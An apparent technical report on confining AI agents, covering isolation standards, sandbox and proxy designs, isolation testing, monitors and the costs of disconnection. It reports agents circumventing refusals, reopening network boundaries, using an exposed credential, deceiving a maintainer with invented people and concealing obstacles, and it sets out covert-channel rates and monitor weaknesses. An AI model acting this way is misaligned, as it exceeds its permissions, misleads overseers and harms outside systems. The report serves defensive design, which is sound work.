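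Two of OpenAI's tests suggest the same. In one, each run begins just after the agent has met a barrier, such as a refusal of access. At maximum effort, Sol looked for a way round in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In the other, the agent works in realistic office software, and every task can be completed by a safe route. Sol circumvented restrictions in 0.4% of cases and Astra in none. The difference between the two tests exaggerates the effect of being blocked, because an agent in the office test may never meet a barrier.

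Mythos 5 is a counterexample, because it can hardly have exhausted the intended routes first. It reached the real internet at action 30 of 1,881 and had settled on its plan by about action 70. Restoring the missing connection doesn't always stop an agent from looking for other routes. In May, one of OpenAI's agents had access to web content but still couldn't find the file it needed, and it then used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for it.

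Agents don't always look for another route when a task is blocked. Astra left the second flag alone in problems it couldn't solve, and all eight of Anthropic's models declined to attack the simulated Hugging Face. Even Sol tried to get round refusals from Codex's automatic reviewer in only 5% of runs. The reviewer tells the agent not to attempt anything similar, and the agent could also pass the test by ending the task or finding a safer alternative.

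In the most direct test of what makes an agent stop, Anthropic restarted its internal research model near the point where it discovered that its target was gone. An added instruction said it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason why a fault in the environment prevented completion. The model stopped within four turns every time. When Anthropic restarted it from a later point, where it was debating whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns in only 40% of cases. During the actual incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to use such an exit eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software prevented it from stopping.

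None of these experiments compares the same agent on the same task, with the same remaining channels, with and without the resource it needs, so none measures the effect of removing that resource. A link between blocked tasks and searching for other routes is plausible and well supported by the incidents, but its size is unknown. An owner can still act on it with little effort, by removing tasks that depend on a closed channel or by giving the agent a working way to report that it can't finish.

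The owner would still have to check those reports, because an agent can also hide an obstacle. When OpenAI disabled models' search tool and gave them a question that called for a web search, Sol failed to mention the problem about ten times as often as Astra.

Developers can also train models to stop when they meet a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic has built training tasks that such an obstacle makes impossible, and the model earns its reward only if it accepts failure and does not try to get round the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early versions of a few of these tasks and another without them. Employees found the second much more usable, perhaps partly because Anthropic had also trained it not to ask unnecessary questions, and Anthropic released that version. The company now believes that removing the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually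 poor behaviour.

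## What complete isolation requires: standards and engineering practice

If owners can't rely on an agent not to use an open channel, they have to close that channel. A useful agent needs at least one open channel, so owners first have to decide what the isolation is for.

### Isolated for what purpose

The head of the university laboratory wanted the agent to have no outside contact. That could mean several things, and each requires different work.

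If the aim is to keep the laboratory's terabyte of measurements from leaking, slow channels hardly matter. If the remaining channels carry at most a thousand bits per second in total, about four gigabytes could leak in a year, or 0.4% of the data. The laboratory could reasonably call the computer isolated for this purpose.

To stop outsiders from giving the agent instructions, the laboratory has to control every file, update and memory stick that comes in, even if it holds little data, because an instruction can be one sentence long. How fast data can leave doesn't matter for this purpose.

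If the aim is to stop the agent from damaging other people's systems, the outgoing channels matter again, even the slow ones.

A useful statement of the isolation's purpose specifies what must not cross the boundary, in which direction, how much is too much, and whether the agent might try to get it across. For example, a technician can work from "the agent must not be able to change anything on a machine outside this room, even if it tries", whereas "offline" leaves these details unspecified.

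How an owner should apply official standards depends heavily on whether the agent might be trying to get around the disconnection. The standards were written mostly with intruders and dishonest employees in mind, so some of their advice needs changing when the threat is a program the owner installed.

### NIST's catalogue of controls

The broadest official text is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of protections for US government computer systems that many other organisations also use. Many of its entries contain blanks, marked "organization-defined", where each organisation fills in its own systems, limits and intervals. One control, for example, is to reduce the capacity of covert channels to a value that the owner chooses, whereas the Orange Book suggested figures. Two owners can follow the catalogue and have very different degrees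 of isolation, so an owner who claims to comply should also say how they filled in the blanks.

The basic rule for network boundaries is to refuse all traffic by default and then allow exceptions. An owner who uses an outside telecommunications service must document each exception, including why it is needed and for how long, and remove any that nobody can still justify. If a firewall or similar device fails, the boundary must stay closed. The catalogue also includes a control for detecting and blocking outgoing traffic that threatens external systems.

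The principle of minimized sharing allows components to share a resource only if it is "absolutely necessary". A separate control prevents information left by one user of a shared resource from reaching the next. That kind of leak closely matches what went wrong at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents found material from earlier attacks in the package store. But the control does not cover covert channels, so an owner who cleared the storage between runs would still have to deal with signals between agents running at the same time.

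The entry on covert channels calls for the owner to identify possible channels and estimate how much information each could carry. Optional additions include measuring them where the system will operate, because the rates may differ significantly from those in a laboratory. NIST accepts that covert channels usually cannot be eliminated completely without a significant loss of performance, much as Lipner concluded in 1975.

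Physical controls are stricter for classified information. An organisation may ban phones and cameras from rooms where people handle it. Systems at different levels of secrecy often share a building, so the catalogue recommends separate, clearly identified cable trays to keep anyone from connecting the wrong systems. Equipment must also follow national rules on emissions, formerly known as TEMPEST. A classified system may still connect to an outside network through an approved boundary device, because the rule forbids only direct connections.

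The emissions control covers only electromagnetic signals, not the sound and vibration channels that researchers have demonstrated. An owner worried about those channels would have to add a rule, such as removing speakers. The catalogue lets an owner either disable ports and disk drives in software or physically remove them, but describes physical removal as stronger.

### Isolating an industrial network

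The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) contains a stricter definition, in guidance for operators of power, water and other essential services on cutting their most important systems off from everything else. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems* lists agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US as partners in the work.

The guidance distinguishes physical separation from isolation. A separate network shares no switches, routers or computing hardware with other networks. An isolated network can be disconnected by its operator and still run. Separation has to come first, because disconnecting a network that depends on outside equipment may stop the service the operator was trying to protect.

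Dependencies on shared services are easy to miss. A control system may have its own cables and still check passwords against the head office's server, take the time from a clock on the internet, or store its backups on a disk that the accounts department also uses. The agencies list these services, as well as those that look up network addresses and issue security certificates, and tell operators to replace them with local versions. Even backup generators shouldn't be controllable from a less critical network. An owner of an AI agent could use the same list to search for shared services.

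Some operators can't isolate their systems physically because their sites are far apart and communicate over a telephone company's lines. The agencies advise them to treat those lines as potentially hostile and to use a dedicated device to encrypt everything sent over them. Encryption stops the telephone company from reading or altering the messages, but the company can still cut the line, and anyone watching can see when the sites communicate and how much they send. NIST's catalogue suggests hiding that pattern by transmitting continuously or at fixed or random times, which is a form of Lampson's masking.

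Encryption wouldn't help confine an agent at one end of the line, because it protects messages from people in between, and the agent is one of the line's intended users.

The agencies also recommend disconnecting in stages. In their example, a fictitious electricity company first blocks remote workers, then remote access from its own premises, then every link between office and control systems, then less important links to other control networks, and finally everything. The company decides in advance what would trigger each step. The agencies think the first four steps, which are partial disconnections, may halt or hinder an attack. But they insist that the plan must end in total isolation, which the operator must be able to sustain. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) set a target of three months.

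Operators isolate a control network mainly to keep intruders out, so not all of their rules suit an owner who wants to keep an agent in. NCSC recommends that all connections to an industrial network start from the inside, so that no outsider can open one. This is good advice for a power station, but in a sandbox it would block outsiders and leave the agent free to contact anyone. Once the agent opened a connection, data could flow both ways.

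### One-way gateways

A data diode solves part of this problem by using hardware to make data flow in only one direction. In a typical design, one side has only a transmitter and the other only a receiver. NCSC's main argument for diodes is that nobody can accidentally restore two-way communication by changing a setting, as can happen with a firewall. A mistake like the one in Irregular's test environment couldn't reverse a diode, though it could open another link that bypasses it.

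The NCSC gives the example of a plant that records its measurements in a database. The plant sends a copy through a one-way link to a second database outside the control network, and office staff use the copy. They get nearly everything they need without being able to send anything to the plant.

A diode that leads into an isolated network will still deliver a malicious file. Owners often check incoming files with software on the receiving side, but a malicious file might exploit a flaw in that software. NCSC therefore expects hardware to verify at least the structure of untrusted content before it will call the arrangement a cross-domain solution, its term for a controlled exchange between networks with different levels of trust.

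The sender also gets no acknowledgement, the problem that led Kang and Moskowitz to design the Pump. A second diode pointing the other way, with software to manage the exchange, can return acknowledgements. Each diode still passes data in only one direction, but together they let information travel both ways, so the protection depends on software again. NCSC classes this arrangement as an "anti-pattern", a common design that engineers should avoid, when the software on the trusted side has to process untrusted content.

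An agent usually needs data to flow both ways. The laboratory could use a data diode to send new measurements in, but the agent's reports would still have to get out. Somebody could read them on a screen in the room and take notes, which would be slow and easy to supervise. That person would be the outgoing channel. If the diode pointed outwards instead, the agent could send its reports freely, along with anything confidential in its files.

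Diodes are better suited to supporting systems. NCSC suggests using them to send logs to an isolated monitoring system, which an owner could do with an agent's logs. Nothing in the monitoring system could then reach the agent through that link, but an AI model reading the logs might still follow instructions the agent had written in them.

### What AI developers changed

Developers and testers of AI models had to adapt these ideas quickly after the incidents of summer 2026. AISI already had a useful scheme that classifies sandboxes by the tools they give the agent, how well they protect the host computer, and what they let the agent reach over the network.

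OpenAI has described more extensive network changes than any other developer. Its new design bans high-risk work from reaching the internet, either directly or through intermediate systems. Two separate sets of controls enforce the ban, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster of computers that hosts it. Other controls are meant to stop an agent from changing its own network boundary, as agents did on 19 July.

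The benefit of the second layer depends on how independent it is of the first. If each layer has a 1% chance of being open and the two fail independently, the chance that both are open is 1 in 10,000. But if one administrator account controls both, an agent that takes over the account can open both. NIST's catalogue conservatively treats a system as only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy component, however many layers it has. That seems too pessimistic for two barriers that an agent has to pass in turn, but it is a fair warning about anything both barriers rely on. Two layers are still better than the setup in Anthropic's evaluations, where the company admits it relied largely on the configuration of the environment.

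OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk agents can still reach. These options aren't equally strong. After OpenAI restricted the package service in early July, agents regained internet access within two days. As an exception to the ban, high-risk work may use a service that supplies cached internet content when a specific task needs it. In May, agents used a service of this kind to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI now allows live fetching only for work that isn't high-risk, and only case by case, which should make the service safer. But if the service records one agent's requests where another can see them, agents could still use it to communicate.

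OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines to protect the host computer. An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which adds another barrier between the program and the host.

METR's *Isolation Levels*, the documentation for its testing software, describes a strict setting with similar protection. The agent starts with no internet access. The person running the test can allow access to particular outside computers or the whole internet, but a test can't grant itself access. The software won't run the test unless it can apply all the strict controls.

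None of METR's hardened environments can give the agent access to a graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI computing. A task that needs one has to run in an ordinary container, without the barrier that protects the kernel. METR suggests compensating by cutting off internet access, monitoring more closely and requiring human approval, or by using dedicated machines. An agent doing AI research may well need a graphics processor, so some of the most capable agents could end up in the weaker environment.

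The agent also needs to reach its model, which usually runs on other computers. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks partners who test its models with reduced safeguards to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default and to allow only one outside connection, to the model. That connection can still give the agent an indirect path to the internet, because some model providers offer web search and similar tools that run on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules have no effect. METR advises treating such a tool as network access. When an operator turns on an optional restriction, METR's system also rejects requests that refer to an image or file by its web address, since the provider would have to fetch it.

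Anthropic also tells partners to keep the keys for this connection outside the sandbox. The University of Cambridge describes the same arrangement for the coding agents its programmers use: the proof that a user has signed in stays on the host computer. An agent that never sees a key can't copy it or leave it for other agents to find. But it can still ask the program that holds the key to act on its behalf, so the owner also has to limit what the key permits.

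Some tests need the internet. For these, Anthropic and the partner decide whether they could reliably detect and stop an agent that went beyond its task. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, and reports that its other evaluations already had detailed network controls. Both rules resemble NIST's requirement to document exceptions, but they apply to a single test rather than a permanent connection, so an old decision is less likely to remain in force after models have improved.

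Protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a different task because the main aim is to stop a large file from leaving. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to the weights. It has also retired some shared internal services and made the rest verify each other's identity. Limiting outgoing traffic works well for files this large, but does little to protect the passwords that give access to them.

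There is little evidence so far about which sandbox designs work best. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, of which five cover isolation designs and only one covers controlling outgoing traffic. Researchers had almost never compared the designs on a shared benchmark. The evidence against lists of forbidden commands is better. One paper in the survey tested 1,709 such lists from public code and found between 69% and 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. This supports refusing everything except what the agent needs, although Rashidi notes that the enforcement methods do nothing about mistakes by whoever writes the rules.

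### A checklist

The table below combines the official controls with the developers' practice and the failures in recorded breaches. An owner doesn't need to apply every row for every purpose. For example, shielding a room against radio emissions would be excessive for an agent that handles only public data but might be able to damage other systems.

| Channel | How to close it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
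| Network | Remove the connection, or refuse everything except listed traffic at two independent boundaries | Anything the listed destinations pass on; mistakes in the rules |
| Shared services | Give the sandbox its own copies, including its clock and password checks | Hardware that sandboxes still share |
| Credentials | Keep them outside the sandbox, with narrow permissions and a separate login for each agent | Whatever the agent can ask the holder of the credential to do |
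| Storage | Use read-only storage where possible, and erase everything else between runs | Results that the owner keeps, and any copies in backups |
| Devices and ports | Physically remove those the system doesn't need | Keyboards, screens and other necessary devices |
| Radios | Remove wireless cards and modems, inspect equipment for undocumented ones, and ban phones from the room | A radio inside a component that nobody opened |
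| Emissions | Use distance and shielding, and remove speakers and microphones | Signals that the shielding doesn't stop, such as low-frequency magnetic fields |
| Removable media | Ban it, or use registered media, check it every time, and allow transfer in one direction only | Harmful files that pass the check |
| Maintenance | Supply the technician's laptop, supervise the visit, and record every part that enters or leaves | Faulty or malicious parts and updates from the supplier |
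| People | Limit who has access, and require two people to approve critical actions | What people remember, and what the agent persuades them to do |

People are probably the hardest channel to close. An owner can remove a port and confirm that it is gone, but somebody has to read the agent's results. In AISI's July exercise, an agent invented several people to win over a software maintainer. NIST's catalogue includes the two-person rule so that no single deception can cause irreversible damage. The rule would work less well if both people had read the same misleading report.

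### An agent that needs software packages

The choice between restricting a service and replacing it is easiest to see with software packages. Suppose the laboratory's agent needs a statistics package to analyse its measurements. The laboratory could supply the package in three ways.

A live proxy is a server that fetches whatever package the agent requests from the public registries. OpenAI used one before the July attack. It is convenient because the agent can get packages nobody anticipated. But the agent's requests cause internet traffic and bring in new code that nobody has examined. If the proxy serves several agents and stores what it fetches, the agents may also be able to leave each other messages.

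A restricted proxy supplies only approved versions of approved packages, accepts only requests to retrieve them, and gives each agent its own login. This removes most of what an agent could do with a live proxy, but the choice of package still carries a little information. With 1,000 approved packages, each request can carry about ten bits, so 26 requests could send a 256-bit key to anyone outside who could see them. The laboratory could hide the requests from outsiders by serving only copies that the proxy already holds.

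The more serious problem is that the proxy is a complicated program with a connection on each side. Its restrictions hold only if it has no flaws that let an agent bypass them, and OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown ones. Disconnecting the proxy from the internet would remove the direct route out, but agents could still communicate through it and might use it to reach other machines on the laboratory's network.

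With a fixed copy, no package service runs while the agent works. Before the run, a staff member downloads the statistics package and all its dependencies on a different computer. They check that the files match what the publishers released, look for known problems, and put the files on read-only storage inside the sandbox. NIST's catalogue has one control for running software from storage that the hardware makes read-only and another for protecting the contents before anyone writes them to that storage. After the run, the laboratory erases everything the agent could write to.

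| | Live proxy | Restricted proxy | Fixed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages available during the run | Anything in the public registries | Approved packages | Packages chosen before the run |
| Information out | Requests that reach the internet | The choice of package, if outsiders can see it | None through the package supply |
| Harmful code in | Anything that someone has published | Harmful code in an approved package | Harmful code that passed the check |
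| Messages between agents | Possible if they share the store | Harder, but possible if they share the store | None through the packages, if each sandbox has its own read-only copy |
| Effect of a flaw in the service | May give the agent a route to the internet | May give the agent a route to the internet | No service to attack |

A fixed copy doesn't protect against harmful code that passed the check. Without a network, such code would have trouble sending anything out, but it could falsify the agent's results or give the agent misleading text to read. The copy also becomes outdated, so the agent may find a package missing, which is the situation that preceded several of the 2026 incidents.

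The laboratory should therefore let the agent report a missing package and then either continue without it or stop. A person can decide whether to include the package in the next copy. The report is a small outgoing channel, since the agent chooses the words, but a person can read each report and refuse an odd request. Updating every sandbox's copy on the same fixed day would also prevent other agents from learning much from the timing of a change.

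A restricted proxy with a tight limit on outgoing traffic may be enough for an owner who only wants to keep a terabyte of data from leaking. The fixed copy is better when the agent holds passwords or could damage outside systems, and especially when its task is to find flaws in software, because it could find one in the proxy. The fixed copy is least practical for a general coding agent whose users might ask for almost anything. Its owner could store a much larger selection of packages in advance, but would then have far more code to check.

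## Checking that isolation holds, and what it costs

After closing every channel on the checklist, an owner still has to check that the agent is isolated. The open connection in Irregular's test environment, for example, went unnoticed for months.

### Comparing the inventory with the real system

NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) calls a network inventory "foundational" because an organisation has to know what it owns before it can rank the risks. In its assessments, the agency keeps finding poorly separated networks and inadequate monitoring.

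Checking each item in the inventory won't reveal a modem that somebody has added. To find one, an inspector has to follow every cable in the room, open the equipment, scan for radio signals and monitor network traffic, then check whether each thing found is listed in the inventory.

The laboratory can also estimate how many channels it has missed by having two people search separately. Suppose one finds 12 channels and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. The second person found two-thirds of the first person's channels. If the second person's 10 channels are also two-thirds of the total, there are about 15. Together the two people found 14, so they have probably missed about one. The estimate is likely to be too low, because some channels, such as a radio hidden inside a printer, are hard for both people to find.

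### Testing from inside

The next step is to try the connections that should be closed, from inside and before the agent starts work. *Parallax* (2026) describes an agent system that does this at every launch. Before the AI model runs, the system tries to read and write files on the host computer, connect to a forbidden address, and reach a supervising program that should be off limits. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start.

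The tests need to run with the agent's own permissions. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that operate computers, gives the agent a separate account and checks the limits on that account before each run. On Ubuntu, a version of Linux, the network filter applies specifically to the agent's account, so testing from an administrator's account wouldn't show whether the filter works. A failed isolation check invalidates the whole run. The Android environment is weaker because its designers can't yet confirm that a network filter is working there. They rely on supplying software offline and removing credentials.

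It also helps to include one connection that should work. Otherwise a broken testing tool produces the same result as a closed network.

A test like the one in *Parallax* would probably have caught the mistake in Irregular's environment, but OpenAI's sandboxes would have passed, because the agents got out through the package service. An owner therefore also has to test whether each permitted service will fetch things from outside or store things where another agent can read them.

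### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the laboratory's technician picks 300 connections at random from all those the computer could attempt, tries them, and finds that none works. If a share p of all possible connections is open, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If 300 tests in a row find no open connections, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean tests, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests.

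This bound is of little use when an agent is looking for a way out. Suppose there are 10,000 possible connections and exactly one is open. The technician's 300 tests have a 3% chance of including it, so the technician will probably find every tested connection blocked. The bound will also be correct, since the true failure rate is only 0.01%. But an agent that tries one connection per second, without repeating any, will find the open one in less than three hours. Anthropic's runs in Irregular's environment each lasted at least ten hours.

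An agent with some understanding of networks would be faster still, because it would start with the most likely connections. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that results on one set of tasks support statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set. An agent searching for an exit doesn't draw its attempts at random from the technician's set, and it may try a channel outside that set, such as a shared disk.

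Even a low failure rate can also leave many runs open when agents run on a large scale. If the 300 tests had instead been thorough checks of 300 randomly chosen runs, a 1% bound would still allow about 1,400 open runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic first reviewed. Seven runs caused all four of Anthropic's incidents.

If the possible connections form a finite list, the technician can try them all. Otherwise, it is better to have someone deliberately search for an opening. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model they are testing look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The model must stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise the test closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

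The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA give similar advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance that uses "super intelligence" for advanced AI. They recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before developers rely on them, but using AI only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems. They also advise developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

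A deliberate search that finds no path out doesn't prove that none exists. OpenAI's agents took about 47 hours to get back onto the internet after the repairs of early July, so the rebuilt package service might well have passed a one-day test. A model that suspects it is being tested may also hold back. Anthropic advises partners to search at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, and each gives an agent another chance to find a path the testers missed.

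### Testing again after every change

A test of isolation applies only to the system as it was at the time, and moving the same task to another computer can invalidate the result. METR's *sandbox network isolation*, a documentation page for its testing software, describes protections that the default setup applies automatically. Those protections don't carry over when somebody runs the task on a local machine or through another cloud provider, and METR tells users to verify isolation there before relying on it.

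Anthropic asks for verification before every evaluation, which is simpler than deciding which changes matter. The US guidance also requires checking and strengthening the containment before restarting agents after an incident.

A new model calls for new checks even if the network hasn't changed, as AISI learned after accepting open internet access for earlier models. A flaw that one model can't exploit may be a usable channel for its successor, so an owner who upgrades the agent should repeat both the deliberate search and the connection tests.

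### Monitors that don't depend on the boundary

Monitoring can catch a path that the tests missed, but only if the monitor can detect traffic that bypasses the boundary. A firewall's log records only what passes through it. At the Indonesian bank, the intruders' mobile modem bypassed the firewalls, so even complete firewall logs would not have shown its traffic. The laboratory could instead watch for radio signals in the room, or ask the campus network's operators to report any traffic from a computer that is supposed to have none.

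A monitor can also depend too heavily on the agent. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports what happened when Anthropic replayed three of its incidents through two monitors. One was the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before it happens, and the other reads records afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions the auto-mode classifier would have blocked | What the later review would have flagged |
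|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions; about 50% with the model's reasoning removed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | The incident, but probably only because the model had described the harm |

Hiding Mythos 5's reasoning from the reviewing monitor would have kept the monitor from being misled by it, but hiding the internal model's reasoning might have concealed an attack that was hard to recognise from the actions alone. An owner could run one monitor that sees the reasoning and another that doesn't, and investigate anything either one flags.

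The monitors Anthropic tested on these records are themselves AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October 2026 that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI to monitor and restrain models under test because of the volume of data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The US guidance warns against relying on AI alone. Simple rules can help, since raising an alarm whenever a supposedly offline computer contacts an outside address doesn't require judging the agent's motives.

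An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it, as OpenAI's missed alerts showed. In *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and to use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. Testing the shutdown would show how long it takes to stop an agent, which the owner needs to know when deciding how fast a remaining channel may be.

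### Independent audits

The people who built a boundary may repeat their own assumptions when they check it. An outsider is more likely to ask why an update server needs internet access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and try to escape from sandboxes. They would also test whether an agent that took over its workload could reach the internet or other internal networks, and whether anyone would notice an escape.

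The paper acknowledges that developers may be reluctant, because the details of a sandbox would be valuable to an attacker. Access has so far ranged from the six days that METR and Redwood had at OpenAI to the employee-level access at Anthropic that Abdullahi reported. Johnson cites critics who object that both companies depend on a few small research organisations and ask why the companies don't use established security firms. That question is fair for network boundaries, which such firms test routinely, but they may have less experience interpreting an agent's behaviour.

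### Searching the records afterwards

Preparing for an outside investigation can reveal mistakes. Anthropic first reviewed its records of 141,006 runs using an agentic search, in which AI agents look through the material, and found three incidents in a day. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that had also been online. Anthropic found that set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while assembling records for METR.

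Anthropic missed this incident partly because its first search left out the set of transcripts that contained it. Reading the other transcripts more carefully would not have uncovered it. Anthropic had published the first three incidents within a week of finding them, and it later said it chose its search method because there were so many records and it wanted to disclose quickly.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. At ten minutes per transcript, people would have needed more than 750 working years to do that review.

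The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is considerably better evidence than the first search provided, but finding incidents the company already knew about is an easy test. A harder test would be to plant realistic examples without telling the people running the search. The first stage also looked for internet access, so it might have missed an agent that left messages in a shared store without contacting any outside address. The second stage relied on a model from the same family as the ones under review, which may make the same mistakes.

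Even a perfect search of old records would have come too late to protect the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious package. Such a search can identify victims and show what to repair, but it can't replace a test beforehand or a monitor that stops the agent.

### What isolation costs

Delay is the easiest burden to document. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its agents attacked outsiders in July. Several of its teams worked on security, with help from NCSC, before it could resume most evaluation about two months later. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still awaiting human review at the end of August.

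Security work also takes a lot of staff time. In April 2026, before any of these incidents came to light, Anthropic began a security effort that redirected about 150 product engineers and paused most new product features. Most teams had finished by early summer. If the engineers spent an average of two months on it, the effort took 25 person-years, though some of that went to reliability and privacy. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies, where its incidents happened.

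Isolation can also make a test less realistic, which is partly why AISI had given its agents internet access. An agent without internet access may fail at an attack it could have completed with a downloaded tool, and the developer may then release a model that is more dangerous than it appeared in the test. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against the risk. Supplying likely tools in advance would recover some of the realism, but nobody can predict everything an attacker might download.

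Controls on what an agent does also block harmless work. Rashidi describes Agent-Sentry, which stopped 94.3% of successful prompt injections in two benchmarks while letting 95.1% of harmless runs through. At that rate, a laboratory that gave its agent 40 harmless tasks a day would see about two blocked. Anthropic's classifiers for hacking flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of three incidents. The company doesn't use them in hacking evaluations, where they would also flag much of the intended work.

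Updates arrive later on an isolated system. If the laboratory replaces its fixed copy of the software every four weeks, a security fix arrives two weeks late on average. Until then, outsiders have more trouble exploiting the flaw it repairs because they can't connect to the computer, but the agent inside can still exploit it.

Inconvenience can also lead staff to use workarounds that reopen a channel, as the unauthorised drive in the Japanese army and the thousands of private drives in Mie Prefecture's offices suggest. An owner who removes a link without providing another way to do the job may end up with a channel that is harder to monitor than the original.

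### The case for partial disconnection

These costs are a good reason to ask whether partial disconnection would be enough. It often prevents the failure an owner worries about most. Anthropic believes isolation would have prevented its four incidents, and that isolation would have been partial, because an agent has to communicate with its model. Closing every other channel would still have kept these agents from reaching the companies they attacked.

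Partial disconnection also reduces how fast data can leave, which may be enough protection for an owner mainly concerned about a large dataset or a model's weights.

Removing the easy routes stops anyone who can't use the hard ones. Skilled groups carried out most of the recorded breaches of air gaps, and a less capable intruder would probably have failed. Removing those routes also contains an agent that tries an outside address once and then reports that it can't finish, even if it would not contain a more persistent agent.

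Delay helps only if the team uses the time to intervene. A team that responded as quickly as AISI's, which stopped its runs within about an hour, could have dealt with the first sign of probing long before OpenAI's agents got past the July repairs.

Closing most channels also makes the remaining traffic easier to monitor. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. On a network with a million requests a day, it raises 10,000 false alarms, and a genuine alarm will probably be lost among them. If the owner closes enough channels that only 1,000 requests a day remain, it raises ten false alarms, which one person can investigate in a morning.

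*FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on setting up software systems, partially disconnects them by routing all their outgoing traffic through a logged proxy that allows only package registries and similar sources. Each run gets its own network, and the designers remove the environment afterwards. The proxy is still a transitive path, much like the one in OpenAI's tests, but the separate environments give agents less opportunity to leave each other messages.

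Limiting what messages contain can help without closing a channel. Rashidi describes a design that converts incoming messages between agents into a fixed format, which strips out manipulative text, and limits outgoing messages to the detail the task requires. Across hundreds of simulations, the design substantially reduced successful attacks and preserved the agents' task performance, which is encouraging, although this is only one study.

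### When it is enough

Partial disconnection can work if the owner knows which channels remain, limits what they carry and monitors them, and if a short message isn't enough to cause the harm.

An owner has to know what the remaining channels are, because they can't limit or monitor a modem that nobody has found. The owner also has to limit these channels, because even a service meant only for software packages can carry other large files. The agent shouldn't be able to change the limit, and the limit should apply to all the channels combined, since an agent can split a large file across several.

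Monitoring has to catch a leak before it does more harm than the laboratory can tolerate. If the laboratory's remaining channels carry a thousand bits per second in total, and it can tolerate losing a megabyte of measurements, its staff have a little over two hours to notice a leak and stop it. If they check the log only on Monday mornings, they need to check it more often or lower the limit on the channels' data rate.

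If a secret or a harmful command fits in a short message, the agent can send it before anyone could realistically respond. The owner then has to remove the secret, take away the agent's ability to issue the command, or hold every message until someone approves it. Approval is practical for an agent that writes one report a day, but much less so for one that sends thousands of requests an hour. The reviewer may also miss a secret that the agent has hidden in the wording of an ordinary report.

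The university laboratory could meet all these conditions if its agent handled only measurements, used a fixed copy of its software and sent its reports through a slow, logged link. If the agent also held an administrator's password for the campus network, the same link would not be restrictive enough.
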